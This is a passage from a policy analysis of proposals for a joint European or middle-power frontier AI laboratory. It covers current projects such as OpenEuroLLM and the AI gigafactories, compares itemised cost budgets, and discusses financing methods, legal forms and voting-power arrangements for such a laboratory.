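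Prelude's main value may be its openness. Researchers can download versions saved during training and work out when the model learned something or began to make a particular mistake, which commercial developers rarely allow. But about 80 per cent of the training material is English, mathematics and computer code, and the European languages that justify the project share the remaining 20 per cent. The design also closely follows Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

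A model of Prelude's size also probably does not need a multinational consortium. In November 2026 the French cloud company OVHcloud announced Olala mini, which has seven billion parameters. OVHcloud trained it alone on public supercomputers, using computing time worth €7 million, and the search engine Qwant already uses it, according to Alliancy's *OVHcloud entraîne Olala mini, son premier LLM maison*. Pooling makes economic sense for models that no single company or country can afford, which does not include Prelude. OpenEuroLLM has started on a model with 32 billion parameters, about the size of the German one.

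### AI gigafactories

Most of the public money is for buildings and chips. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited companies to bid for up to seven AI gigafactories, and bidding closed on 12 November. *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion. Public money may cover no more than 35 per cent of the investment.

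The table combines the chip numbers in Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro* with the EU payments in ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The totals assume that the Commission selects all seven projects and that each receives the maximum.

| | Up to four smaller projects | Up to three larger projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per project | 25,000–75,000 | 40,000–100,000 | 220,000–600,000 |
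| EU money per project, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money per project, second phase | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |

Participating governments have to match the EU's contribution, which brings the public total to €10 billion. Antena 3 also reports that the Commission has set aside €1 billion and expects the other €4 billion from the next long-term EU budget, which governments are still negotiating. These sums match the two phases in the table, so the first phase has its EU money, but expanding the sites to full size depends on the next budget.

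The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and the sites should begin operating within 18 months of signing their contracts. Most will probably not be ready before the second half of 2028. Even the smallest site would have more than twice the number of chips implied by EFAI's proposed hours.

A gigafactory would still lack most of what a laboratory needs. Like EuroHPC's existing machines, the sites in the European Commission's *AI Gigafactories* would serve many separate users, and nobody would hire a common research team or decide which model to build. According to Axner, EuroHPC had given 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects by January 2026. A node is one server in a supercomputer, so the average project received the equivalent of about seven servers for a year. This is a sensible way to support thousands of scientists, but no project could train a frontier model with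 that share.

A joint laboratory could, however, rent much of a gigafactory instead of building its own. The contracts would have to let one user reserve that much capacity, because a laboratory that needs 50,000 chips for three months cannot share them with hundreds of other users.

Octave Klaba, the chief executive of OVHcloud, doubts that the sites will have enough customers. He argues that splitting the financing of each site equally between the EU and a member state produces a race between national projects, according to CNA's *Half of OVHcloud capacity is available, AI model launching in early 2027*. He also thinks a proposed public commitment to buy €200 million of AI services over five years is far too small to justify the private investment. OVHcloud sells computing services and has spare capacity, so Klaba has reason to dislike subsidised competitors.

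In response to similar doubts, a Commission official said that demand already exceeds the capacity of Europe's existing infrastructure. This only partly answers the objection, because scientists and start-ups often use EuroHPC machines free of charge, and demand for free computing time does not show how many would pay the prices that private investors need. Governments could settle the question of demand by signing purchase contracts before construction, much as the founders of Airbus tried to secure airline orders.

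### Old money and new money

Critics of EU policy also complain that large AI funding totals often include relabelled money that was already in the budget. The Commission launched InvestAI in February 2025 with a headline figure of €200 billion, of which companies had pledged €150 billion and the EU was to provide €50 billion, according to TechTarget's *The €200B gamble*. Only €20 billion was for gigafactories. RCR Wireless' *Inside InvestAI* (2025) reports that the first EU contributions would come from the existing programmes Digital Europe, Horizon Europe and InvestEU.

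RAISE, the network of research institutions that the Commission launched later that year, also draws on Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science* (Gülen, 2025) lists €600 million for access to AI gigafactories among RAISE's funds. None of the gigafactories existed then, and the Commission had not yet opened bidding for them. Adding RAISE's funds to the money for gigafactories could also count some computing capacity twice, once when investors pay to build it and again when researchers pay to use it.

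The Commission's defence is that it uses the EU budget to attract private money. It hopes that by accepting more of the risk than other investors, it can persuade them to pay for projects they would otherwise avoid. Moving €1 from an old programme to a gigafactory could be worthwhile if it brought in €2 of private money that Europe would not otherwise have received. The Commission has also been open about where the first contributions come from.

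The defence is reasonable for the gigafactories, where private investors will have to sign contracts and pay. It is weaker for the €150 billion, because companies had reasons to invest in AI anyway and may have included plans they had already made. The critics are right that when the Commission uses Horizon Europe money to buy computing time, it has less for other research. The EU money that is certain for the gigafactories comes from the current budget, and most of the additional money still needs the governments' agreement.

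### Coordination at a small scale

The table shows how far each project had got by early December 2026.

| Project | Money promised | Money paid | Computing time | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | About €3 million, as computing time | Grant used in full | About 1 million GPU-hours for the main run | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters |
| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million | Grant under way | Over 10 million GPU-hours granted | Prelude, 9 billion parameters |
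| EUROPA | Computing time only | – | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC for a year, in use | Due in June 2027 |
| EFAI | Over €1 billion, partly in kind | None to the laboratory | 100 million GPU-hours a year under study | None |
| Gigafactories | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private | None for construction | None yet | Not their purpose |

BigScience and OpenEuroLLM show that people from many institutions can agree on a design, prepare the data and complete a training run on public machines. A four-month delay is mild by the standards of joint technology projects. These results are useful because the partners in Europa and Unidata, the failed rocket and computer projects, never got their work to fit together.

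Access to computing power has been a recurring difficulty. A company that owns its cluster can move chips from one project to another, but OpenEuroLLM had been running for ten months when it received its grant of more than 10 million GPU-hours in December 2025. The grant covers four supercomputers with different kinds of chips, so the engineers have to adapt their software to each. Hajič later called developing a model within a large consortium challenging, and named computing time for the final models as a major remaining problem, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM first year progress and next steps*.

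The projects also draw on the same small group of organisations. Fraunhofer takes part in EUROPA, OpenEuroLLM and the German consortium behind Soofi S, and the German company Ellamind belongs to two of the three. Sharing partners spreads knowledge, but each of these organisations has to divide its best engineers among several models. Governments also keep adding programmes, and nineteen European countries have signed a manifesto for a federated network of AI services for industry, according to Key4biz's *AI, 19 Paesi UE al lavoro su una nuova infrastruttura federata*.

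Private partners can also change owners during a project. In April 2026 Canada's Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, a German company whose research arm is a member of OpenEuroLLM. The sale did not stop the project, but it would have been a much greater risk to a consortium that depended on such a partner for its main training run.

These projects do not show what a fully funded frontier laboratory could do. OpenEuroLLM could not have matched OpenAI on €37.4 million even with perfect management, so its small model is not evidence that multinational teams are incapable. Finishing that model is also only weak evidence that such teams could run a frontier laboratory. No multinational project has yet had to recruit hundreds of highly paid specialists, keep tens of thousands of chips working together or persuade governments to pay again after a disappointing first model, as a frontier laboratory would.

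EUROPA's release in June 2027 should be more informative, provided that independent testers compare it with the best open-weight and commercial models available then. If it came close to them, advocates could argue that a European team had done well with very few public chips, though Domyn's own machines might explain much of the result. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because nobody could tell whether the team or the 2.5 per cent had caused it.

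## What a frontier lab would cost its members

None of the current projects has a budget for reaching the frontier, so the proposals are the best guide to the cost. Two of them give itemised budgets, one of about $35 billion over three years and the other of $500 billion over four. The budgets differ much more in the size of the laboratory than in the cost of a chip or a building.

### Two budgets, item by item

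The Centre for Future Generations drew up the smaller budget in 2024. It includes €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, which contain two AI chips each and cost €65,000 apiece. Network equipment adds 43 per cent to that, and buildings, cooling and power equipment cost €14 million per megawatt for 470 megawatts. The 3,000 staff cost an average of €500,000 a year each. With electricity and other running costs, the total is €31.5 billion. Under the budget's own assumptions, the network should cost €5.6 billion instead of the €5 billion listed, and electricity €0.9 billion instead of €1.5 billion, but these errors cancel out.

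The larger budget dates from June 2026, when the American government had just used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimated that middle powers would need about 3 million chips of the same Nvidia generation, using 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, to build their own frontier model. Unlike the smaller budget, his also covers buying roughly half of the middle powers' AI companies, renting computers until the laboratory's own are ready, and paying for access to American AI agents that write code. Another $80 billion would go on cheaper electricity for industry, payments to regions with data centres and similar measures to keep voters' support, which he calls "effectively a package of bribes".

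The table gives both budgets in dollars, at $1.10 to the euro.

| | Centre for Future Generations | Leicht |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Three years | Four years |
| AI chips | 400,000 | 3 million |
| Chips and data centres | $27 billion | $275–300 billion |
| Temporary computing | – | $25 billion |
| Staff | $5 billion | $65 billion |
| Buying existing firms | – | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid | $2 billion | $13 billion |
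| American AI agents | – | $3 billion |
| Reducing political opposition | – | $80 billion |
| Other running costs | $1 billion | – |
| Total | $35 billion | About $500 billion |

Some of Leicht's smaller items are also questionable. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the $5 million to $8 million a year he suggests, they would cost only $3 billion to $5 billion over four years. At the electricity price the Centre for Future Generations assumed, his $3 billion for electricity would cover less than a year at full power. Neither discrepancy changes the total by much. He admits that his chip and data centre figures "might be off by a lot" and claims only that they are of the right order of magnitude.

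The two budgets are fairly close on the cost of hardware. Including the building and network, a chip costs about $67,000 in the smaller budget and $92,000 to $100,000 in the larger one, where Leicht added a premium for inexperience and for buying in a tight market. By aicentral's figures, Mistral's loan for its data centre near Paris works out at $60,000 a chip, which suggests that the lower price is realistic, though the loan may not have covered the whole cost.

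### Why the totals are so far apart

Chips and data centres account for about $260 billion of the $465 billion difference, partly because the estimates are for different years. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading AI computing cluster will grow 1.9-fold each year, in line with the trend since 2019. At that rate, $27 billion of hardware in 2024 corresponds to about $97 billion in 2026.

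Most of the remaining difference in cost comes from the proposals' different aims. The Centre for Future Generations advised Europe not to try to beat American companies at their own approach. It recommended three to ten research programmes on neglected methods, with enough compute to scale up whichever one worked. Leicht considers such research unlikely to succeed and would pay only for the approach that has already produced frontier models. He therefore based the laboratory's size on the computing capacity that one major American developer already plans to build. This has to support many experiments and the laboratory's own AI agents, which he expects to do much of the research.

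The budgets also differ greatly on pay. Both assume about 3,000 staff, but Leicht allows an average of $3.3 million a year per person, six times the figure in the smaller budget. He argues that a public laboratory cannot offer shares that might make its employees rich, so it must pay in cash. He adds $10 billion to compensate recruits for shares they would forfeit by leaving American companies. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful that researchers would come for a responsible project in their home countries. Neither side has tested its view by trying to hire anyone, and a consortium could learn a lot by approaching twenty suitable people before buying any chips.

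Two other proposals are harder to compare because they do not give a full budget. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that between 2025 and 2028 the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion, and the cost of a leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. A consortium that bought one such cluster a year from 2026 to 2028 would spend $37 billion, about as much as the smaller budget. That figure excludes salaries and the cost of serving users, and leading companies may build several clusters a year. The proposal also relies on more than €20 billion of computing capacity that the EU has already committed to. Many other users expect a share of that capacity, so using it would not be free.

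Tan and colleagues propose starting far smaller, with ten people spending three months building a first product from existing open models. The work would use 100,000 GPU-hours, costing about $150,000 excluding salaries, compared with the $2 billion they estimate for a leading model. The project would not produce a frontier model, but it would show whether the partners can work together and whether anyone wants the product. Tan and colleagues also want clear milestones and a plan for closing the company if it misses them.

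### What the leading companies spend

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), it had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year. Its operating costs were therefore about $17 billion, or $34 billion a year at the same pace. The smaller budget looked competitive in 2024 but no longer does, since it was meant to last three years and would have covered Anthropic's costs for only one. Some of those costs come from serving customers, but Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure had nearly quadrupled in a year, to $8.95 billion.

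OpenAI plans to spend more than even Leicht's budget of $125 billion a year. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026) reports that the company expects to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure and $262 billion on everything else from 2026 to 2030, or about $224 billion a year in total. But much of OpenAI's computing capacity is for users. In an earlier forecast, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026), training accounted for nearly $440 billion of a $665 billion total. Training would therefore average about $88 billion a year over five years, similar to Leicht's computing costs of $78 billion a year, which include rented machines.

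This agreement is only as reliable as OpenAI's forecasts, which change quickly. The company gave investors a compute target of $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026). By December it expected to burn $45 billion in cash that year (CNA, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026), up from its February forecast of $25 billion. If a company with its own data can be this far off within a year, governments should not expect a four-year budget to hold.

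Abecassis and colleagues also cite the $300 billion that American companies were expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. Leicht warns against comparing his laboratory with the large cloud companies, which is reasonable because those companies build capacity for billions of users.

These figures are gross costs, and customers can pay a large part of them. OpenAI expects its revenue to cover three-quarters of its spending through 2030. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it has used only about $10 billion of its investors' money, partly by renting computers instead of buying them. In return, it has signed agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of them conditional, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

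A consortium could rent compute too, but probably only from American companies, and it could not count on similar revenue. Mistral, the most successful AI developer in the EU, was earning about $400 million a year in revenue at the start of 2026. A laboratory that did not offer its models to users would need less compute but would also give up its best chance of covering its own costs. Members that wanted only research would have to pay the full cost for as long as the laboratory existed.

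### Why one training run is a poor guide

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That is nearly 300 times the figure of less than $6 million for training DeepSeek's V3, which politicians sometimes cite to argue that a frontier model need not cost much. The lower figure covers only the GPU-hours of the main run, at $2 each, and not salaries, failed attempts or the purchase of the chips.

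Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only a minority of this went to the final training runs of its released models. Researchers cannot tell in advance which ideas will work, so they pay for many experiments to get one good model.

Leicht adds that training has become much more expensive since 2025, and that a laboratory now also needs compute to run its own AI agents. Abecassis and colleagues state that their projections are for single runs and clusters, not annual budgets. A government that budgeted only for the final training run would leave its team without money for the research needed to work out how to train the model.

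### The cheaper option of staying behind

A consortium could save a lot of money by aiming to stay some months behind the leaders. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Abecassis and colleagues put the lag of open models at about three months for some capabilities and more than six months in general.

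A follower pays less for two reasons. It copies a model that was itself cheaper to train than the newest one, and it can use better methods than the original developer had. Abecassis and colleagues assume that the cost of a leading run grows 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI researchers found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives:

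cost of a follower's run ≈ cost of a frontier run ÷ 6.8ᵗ

where *t* is the lag in years. The table applies this to the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for a leading run in 2028.

| Lag | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|
| None | $6.6 billion |
| 3 months | $4.1 billion |
| 7 months | $2.2 billion |
| 12 months | $1.0 billion |

These savings are uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate of the halving time ranged from 5 to 14 months, and the formula assumes that followers can find out how the leaders did it. The formula covers only the training run, although followers should also save on experiments because they know which results are possible.

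The budgets of existing followers also suggest that this option is comparatively cheap. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer of open models, spent about $300 million on research and development in 2024. Mistral had raised roughly $3 billion by early 2026. Costs have risen since, and a European laboratory recruiting in California would pay higher salaries than Chinese companies do. A reasonable guess for a joint follower today is $2 billion to $5 billion a year, compared with almost $12 billion a year for the smaller of the two budgets.

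Leicht thinks a follower would be useless however little it cost. If the United States restricts access to its best models, followers will not be able to study or copy them and will fall further behind. Otherwise, countries can import the models. Abecassis and colleagues add that a follower brings hidden costs, because an economy that uses weaker AI is less efficient and the leaders can reinvest their larger profits.

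Leicht's argument leaves out the cases in between. The United States might cut off access for a few months, or export good models while keeping the best for itself. A follower would limit the damage in either case, even if it could not fully replace American models. Leicht concedes that followers weaken American leverage and provide secure models for work that does not need the best. His objection is stronger if AI agents soon do most AI research, because the leaders would then advance faster than anyone could copy them.

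### Which inputs are guesses

The table shows the effect on total cost of changing one input at a time. The number of chips affects the total more than any price does, and choosing that number means deciding what the laboratory should do. The estimates for pay and political costs are the weakest.

| Change | Smaller budget, $35 billion | Larger budget, $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many chips | +$29 billion (83%) | +$290 billion (58%) |
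| Hardware costs 25% more | +$7 billion (19%) | +$72 billion (14%) |
| Staff paid at the other budget's average | +$25 billion (72%) | –$33 billion (7%) |
| Electricity costs twice as much | +$2 billion (5%) | +$3 billion (under 1%) |
| No payments to reduce opposition | No change | –$80 billion (16%) |

If its 3,000 staff cost as much as Leicht expects, the smaller budget rises to $60 billion, and salaries replace hardware as the largest item. Hardware might cost less than either budget assumes, since The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) carried a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. An overrun of 73 per cent, the average for IT projects in Flyvbjerg and Gardner's data, would add $25 billion to the smaller budget and $365 billion to the larger one.

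Members would have to keep paying for either laboratory. Replacing the smaller one's chips and network every four years would cost about $5 billion a year, and staff, electricity and other running costs would add $2.6 billion a year. This spending would only keep the laboratory the same size while its competitors kept growing.

### What each member would pay

Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely coalition. The table divides both budgets among them in proportion to GDP, using rounded 2025 figures, and shows Germany's part of the EU share separately.

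| | GDP | Smaller budget, per year | Larger budget, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $21 trillion | $9.8 billion | $105 billion |
| *of which Germany* | $5 trillion | $2.3 billion | $25 billion |
| Canada | $2.3 trillion | $1.1 billion | $11 billion |
| Australia | $1.8 trillion | $0.8 billion | $9 billion |
| Total | $25.1 trillion | $11.7 billion | $125 billion |
| Share of GDP | | 0.05% | 0.5% |

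Horizon Europe has about €95 billion for the seven years to 2027. The EU's share of the smaller budget would be about two-thirds of what the programme spends in an average year. Its share of the larger one would be equivalent to the programme's full seven-year funding every year.

Governments have sometimes raised sums this large. Germany's share of the larger budget would be about €90 billion over four years, slightly less than the €100 billion special fund it created for its armed forces in 2022. It created that fund after Russia invaded Ukraine, and voters might not see AI as a comparable emergency. If Britain, Japan and South Korea also joined, the cost would fall from 0.5 to about 0.36 per cent of the members' GDP, but Leicht does not expect them to join.

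The EU institutions could not pay for the larger laboratory on their own. Warso (2026) points out in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* that the European Commission works within a fixed seven-year budget and can mostly only move money between programmes. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission's president has said the EU needs at least €500 billion of investment for "tech sovereignty" as a whole. The EU's share of Leicht's laboratory would take about €380 billion of that, leaving only about €120 billion for chip factories, cloud services and everything else. The European Future AI Initiative, at just over €1 billion, is less than 1% of either amount.

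### Grants, shares and other ways to pay

Members would not have to pay all of this in cash up front. The main ways of paying differ in when the money is due and who bears the loss if the laboratory fails.

| Method | When members pay | If the laboratory fails | If it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | At the start or in stages | Members lose the money | No direct return |
| Equity | At the start | Members hold shares worth little | Members receive dividends or sell shares |
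| Loan guarantee | Only if the laboratory defaults | Members repay the lenders | Members pay nothing |
| Advance purchase | On delivery | Members pay nothing | Members pay and receive a service |
| Launch aid | At the start | Members lose most of the loan | The laboratory repays it out of sales |

Grants suit research that may never earn money. Governments can limit their losses by paying in stages, as with the AI gigafactories, where the smaller sites must triple their capacity in the second phase, according to ITPro. For a laboratory, it would be better to make later payments depend on its models passing an independent test than on installing more chips.

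Equity gives members a share of any success. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, propose a shareholder system that pays dividends from commercial models. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the European Commission is also working on a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which could invest in AI companies. Leicht proposes barring members from withdrawing their capital early, so a government that left would lose its stake. The possible returns vary widely. Reports before Anthropic's planned listing valued it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, while Mistral was worth $13.7 billion in early 2026. If members spent $35 billion on a laboratory that ended up worth as much as Mistral, they would lose about 60 per cent of their money.

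Loan guarantees can have a large expected cost, but they are tempting because they add almost nothing to this year's budget. Suppose members guarantee a $10 billion loan for chips, the chance of default is 30 per cent, and the chips could then be sold for 40 per cent of the loan. The expected cost is $1.8 billion. If falling demand cut the resale value to 20 per cent of the loan, the expected cost would rise to $2.4 billion. Guarantees work better for data centres, which lenders can seize and sell, than for salaries.

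In an advance purchase, governments promise to buy the laboratory's services if they meet an agreed standard. This protects taxpayers best, but the laboratory gets no money until it has a product, unless a bank lends against the promise. The laboratory would also need very large sales. ICLE, an American research centre for law and economics, cites an estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models for customers rose from below 40 per cent to more than 70 per cent within months. To cover the smaller budget, a laboratory would need sales of $17 billion a year at a 70 per cent margin, or $29 billion at 40 per cent. Ministries and hospitals are unlikely to buy that much soon.

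A joint laboratory could, however, be a useful customer for Europe's AI gigafactories. The Berlin technology policy institute interface doubts that they can find a buyer with exceptionally high demand, because Europe has only one leading AI developer, Mistral. A consortium that promised to rent a large part of one site would make that site easier to finance.

Repayment of launch aid would depend on sales, as it did at Airbus. To repay $35 billion through a 10 per cent levy on revenue, the laboratory would have to sell $350 billion of services. OpenAI hopes to reach that amount in 2030 alone, while Mistral would need almost 900 years at its early 2026 revenue.

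Members could combine these methods. In the smaller budget, they could guarantee loans for the $27 billion of hardware and pay the other $8 billion through grants or equity. If the laboratory failed and the chips and buildings sold for 40 per cent of their price, members would lose about $24 billion, including just over $16 billion on the guarantees.

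## How a shared lab could be owned and governed

Governments that pay billions for a laboratory will want a say in what it does, but a laboratory that must consult all of them before acting will be slow. Every proposal for a joint AI laboratory tries to avoid this problem. Because these designs are untested, the best available way to judge them is to check whether their parts are compatible and whether similar rules have worked elsewhere.

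### The main designs

Tan and colleagues propose a joint Public AI Company that builds on existing organisations. Each country would choose a private firm, a public laboratory or a new partnership as its national entity. The company would train the base models, and the national entities would adapt them and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines fly the aircraft that Airbus builds. Tan and colleagues advise starting with four laboratories rather than twenty.

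The Centre for Future Generations would create a new institution instead. Its 2024 report proposed a central hub, several computing centres and two levels of security, and Petropoulos and colleagues added the governing bodies in 2025. A board of national representatives would set strategy, with advice from two boards of independent experts. An executive director would run the institution, and programme directors would choose their own partners and award grants. In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre comments on a plan by France, Germany and the European Commission, apparently the forerunner of EFAI. It welcomes the plan's non-profit form because researchers would face less pressure to release products quickly.

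Abecassis and colleagues offer general principles rather than a detailed structure. They want a few core sites, managers who can act freely within limits set by the members, and several levels of membership, from founder to research partner. Because they leave most decisions about ownership to the founding governments, their proposal is easier to agree with but harder to test.

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian policy institute, is more concerned with danger than with competition. It considers why countries that fear highly advanced AI might build it together rather than in rival national projects. For governance rules, it looks to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses. The managers of those laboratories succeed if nothing escapes, so their rules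 would suit a research institute better than a company that has to win customers.

Leicht proposes putting about seven founders in charge of a laboratory that closely resembles a private company. Governments would provide most of the money and own the shares, but stay out of the technical work. Each government would appoint a "project czar", a senior official with a small expert team, to handle all contact with the laboratory.

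These plans for middle powers leave out the United States. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* considers a coalition of democracies, including the United States, that would develop AGI, meaning AI that could do most of the work people do. In a related note, Forethought proposes an American-led project modelled on Intelsat that would also benefit non-members. A laboratory with one dominant member would reach decisions more easily, but the other members would have less reason to think of it as theirs.

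### Five legal forms

The legal form affects how soon the laboratory can start, whether it can pay enough to recruit good researchers, and who pays if it fails.

| Form | Time to set up | Hiring and pay | Who bears the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | Usually two years or more | Its own rules, often with tax-free salaries | The body itself, unless the treaty says otherwise |
| Joint Undertaking | Ten months for EuroHPC | EU pay scales, unless its founding regulation allows exceptions | Members, normally up to their contributions |
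| EDIC | About a year | Its own rules, under national labour law | Members, normally up to their contributions |
| State-owned company | Weeks to register, months to approve | Whatever the owners allow | Shareholders, up to their capital and any guarantees |
| Cooperative | A few months | As in a company | Members, usually up to their shares |

A treaty gives a laboratory the most protection, because no single government can change the rules, but it may not protect the laboratory's creditors. The International Tin Council, which more than twenty states had set up to keep the price of tin stable, ran out of money in 1985 owing banks and brokers several hundred million pounds. Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that the member states did not have to pay, although they later covered part of the debt in a settlement. A company asked to build a data centre for a new treaty body would probably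 want government guarantees first.

Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a Joint Undertaking, which can take public and private money, develop products and, if its board agrees, distribute profits to members. They rely on a legal comparison by the Good Lobby, a campaign group. The comparison covered six existing institutions, including CERN, EuroHPC and the Belgian chip research centre Imec, but no European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC).

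Petropoulos and colleagues are least convincing on pay. They argue that a Joint Undertaking can offer competitive salaries and that EuroHPC's restrictive terms were voluntary. But the EU regulation that created EuroHPC applies the EU's staff rules, and even the top grade on the EU pay scale earns well below the €500,000 that the Centre for Future Generations budgeted for the average employee. Governments would have to write an exception into the new laboratory's regulation, and other EU bodies would soon ask for the same. Petropoulos and colleagues also want Britain, Switzerland and Canada as founding members. Only EU governments can adopt or amend such a regulation, so these three could not vote on the laboratory's basic rules.

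EFAI's founders have chosen an EDIC, which the Commission creates by formal decision at the request of at least three EU states. The Commission set up the first ones in February 2024, about thirteen months after the law that allows them took effect. Because the laboratory would be a separate company owned by the EDIC, it could pay market salaries, and its managers would deal with one owner instead of seven. Each country still has to complete its national procedures before it can join, according to Libnanews.

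A state-owned company is the quickest to set up and has the most freedom in hiring, but its owners can also sell it or change its purpose quickly. A treaty can limit this, as it does for Urenco, which enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. The British and Dutch states each own a third of the company, and two German energy firms own the rest. Under a treaty signed in 1970, a committee of the British, Dutch and German governments controls who may have the technology.

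A cooperative belongs to the organisations that use its services. Tan and colleagues mention the early Visa, a card network that competing American banks owned together from 1970 and that became a listed company in 2008. A cooperative would suit their national entities, which would all use the same base model. But cooperatives usually offer outside investors little return or control, so the members have to supply most of the capital themselves. The banks could manage that for a payment network, but it would be much harder for the members of a laboratory that needs billions of euros of chips.

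For governments that want to start within a year, a company seems the best choice, either under an EDIC or followed by a treaty. Urenco and Intelsat suggest that a commercial operation and a treaty can work well together. A Joint Undertaking would be a good alternative only if the EU's governments agreed to the exception on pay.

### How votes turn into power

Members can vote in three main ways. With equal voting, each member has one vote, as in CERN's council. With contribution-weighted voting, a member's votes depend on how much it pays, much as votes in Intelsat depended on how much each member used its satellites. With a double majority, a decision needs the support of most members, and those members must also contribute most of the money.

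Suppose that countries A, B, C, D and E pay 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 per cent of a laboratory's budget. A member has power when its vote changes the result, so one way to measure power is to list every combination of members that could pass a decision and count how often each member could defeat it by leaving. Dividing by the total for all members gives each one's share:

power of a member = winning combinations it could defeat by leaving ÷ the total of such cases for all members

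| Member | Pays | Equal votes | Weighted, over 50% needed | Weighted, 70% needed | Double majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 20% | 38% | 37% | 29% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 23% | 26% | 21% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 23% | 16% | 21% |
| D | 12% | 20% | 8% | 16% | 14% |
| E | 8% | 20% | 8% | 5% | 14% |

With weighted votes and a simple majority, D and E have the same power, although D pays 50% more. Either one's vote changes the outcome only when both join A or when it alone joins B and C. B and C also have the same power as each other.

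At a threshold of 70 per cent, A can block any decision alone, because the others have only 65 per cent between them. No other member can do this. D now has as much power as C, which pays far more. E has almost none, because its vote matters only when A, C and D agree and B does not. A small country should do this calculation before it accepts a high threshold as protection.

With equal voting, C, D and E could instead outvote A and B while paying only 40 per cent of the cost, and A might then refuse to pay its 35 per cent. A double majority prevents either group from deciding alone.

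Petropoulos and colleagues propose votes that depend partly on contributions, with a supermajority for major decisions. If half the votes were shared equally and half in proportion to payments, A would have 27.5 per cent of them and could no longer block a decision alone at a 70 per cent threshold. D and E would together have 30 per cent, just short of what they would need to block one. This seems a fair compromise for members of similar size, but a country that paid more than half the cost would be harder to persuade.

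The power measure treats all combinations of governments as equally likely, but in practice some are more likely than others. If A and B always voted together, they would control every decision under a simple majority rule, but would still need C or D under a 70 per cent threshold.

Weighted voting also requires members to agree on what each contribution is worth. Abecassis and colleagues would let members contribute money, computing time, data or staff, and receive access to the models in proportion. But if the laboratory counted an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one, a country could gain votes by handing over machines its own scientists no longer wanted. Hiring an outside valuer, or pricing computing time at what it would cost to rent machines for the same work, would reduce the problem.

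### Who chooses the director and the research

In the design by Petropoulos and colleagues, the national representatives appoint and can replace the executive director. The director picks the heads of research, infrastructure, security and operations, but needs the representatives' permission to add layers of management. The representatives decide on strategy, membership and major plans to scale up or release models. They receive quarterly reports and have no say in daily work.

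Programme directors would propose the research. A candidate would spend three months refining a plan with a panel of independent experts, and the leadership would then decide whether to fund it. Petropoulos and colleagues took this procedure from ARIA, a British research agency founded in 2023, which does most of its checking before a programme starts. The panel's independence is doubtful because the research director would appoint its members and also answer for the programmes they review. Experts who hoped to be appointed again would have a reason to review leniently. It would be better for the national representatives or their advisory boards to choose the panels.

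Leicht relies more on choosing the right people than on procedures. His czars would warn the laboratory when it came close to something governments could not accept, and warn governments when they were getting in the way, but they would not give technical orders. As the main shareholders, governments could presumably still replace the founders, but this might be difficult. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

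The Centre for Future Generations wants a leader with both scientific credibility and political skill, and cites Matt Clifford, who helped found Britain's AI Safety Institute, as an example. But that institute tests other developers' models and answers to one government. Someone who can manage a huge training run and also satisfy seven or ten governments would be much harder to find.

Written rules may not be enough to keep ministers out of daily decisions. If they approve the budget every year, they can threaten to cut it until the director does what they want. A budget fixed for several years would make this harder, especially if later payments depended on independent tests rather than renegotiation. EFAI's advisory committee offers a small safeguard of another kind. According to Libnanews, the committee's researchers and entrepreneurs sit in a personal capacity, so they do not formally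 speak for a government or company.

### One site or several

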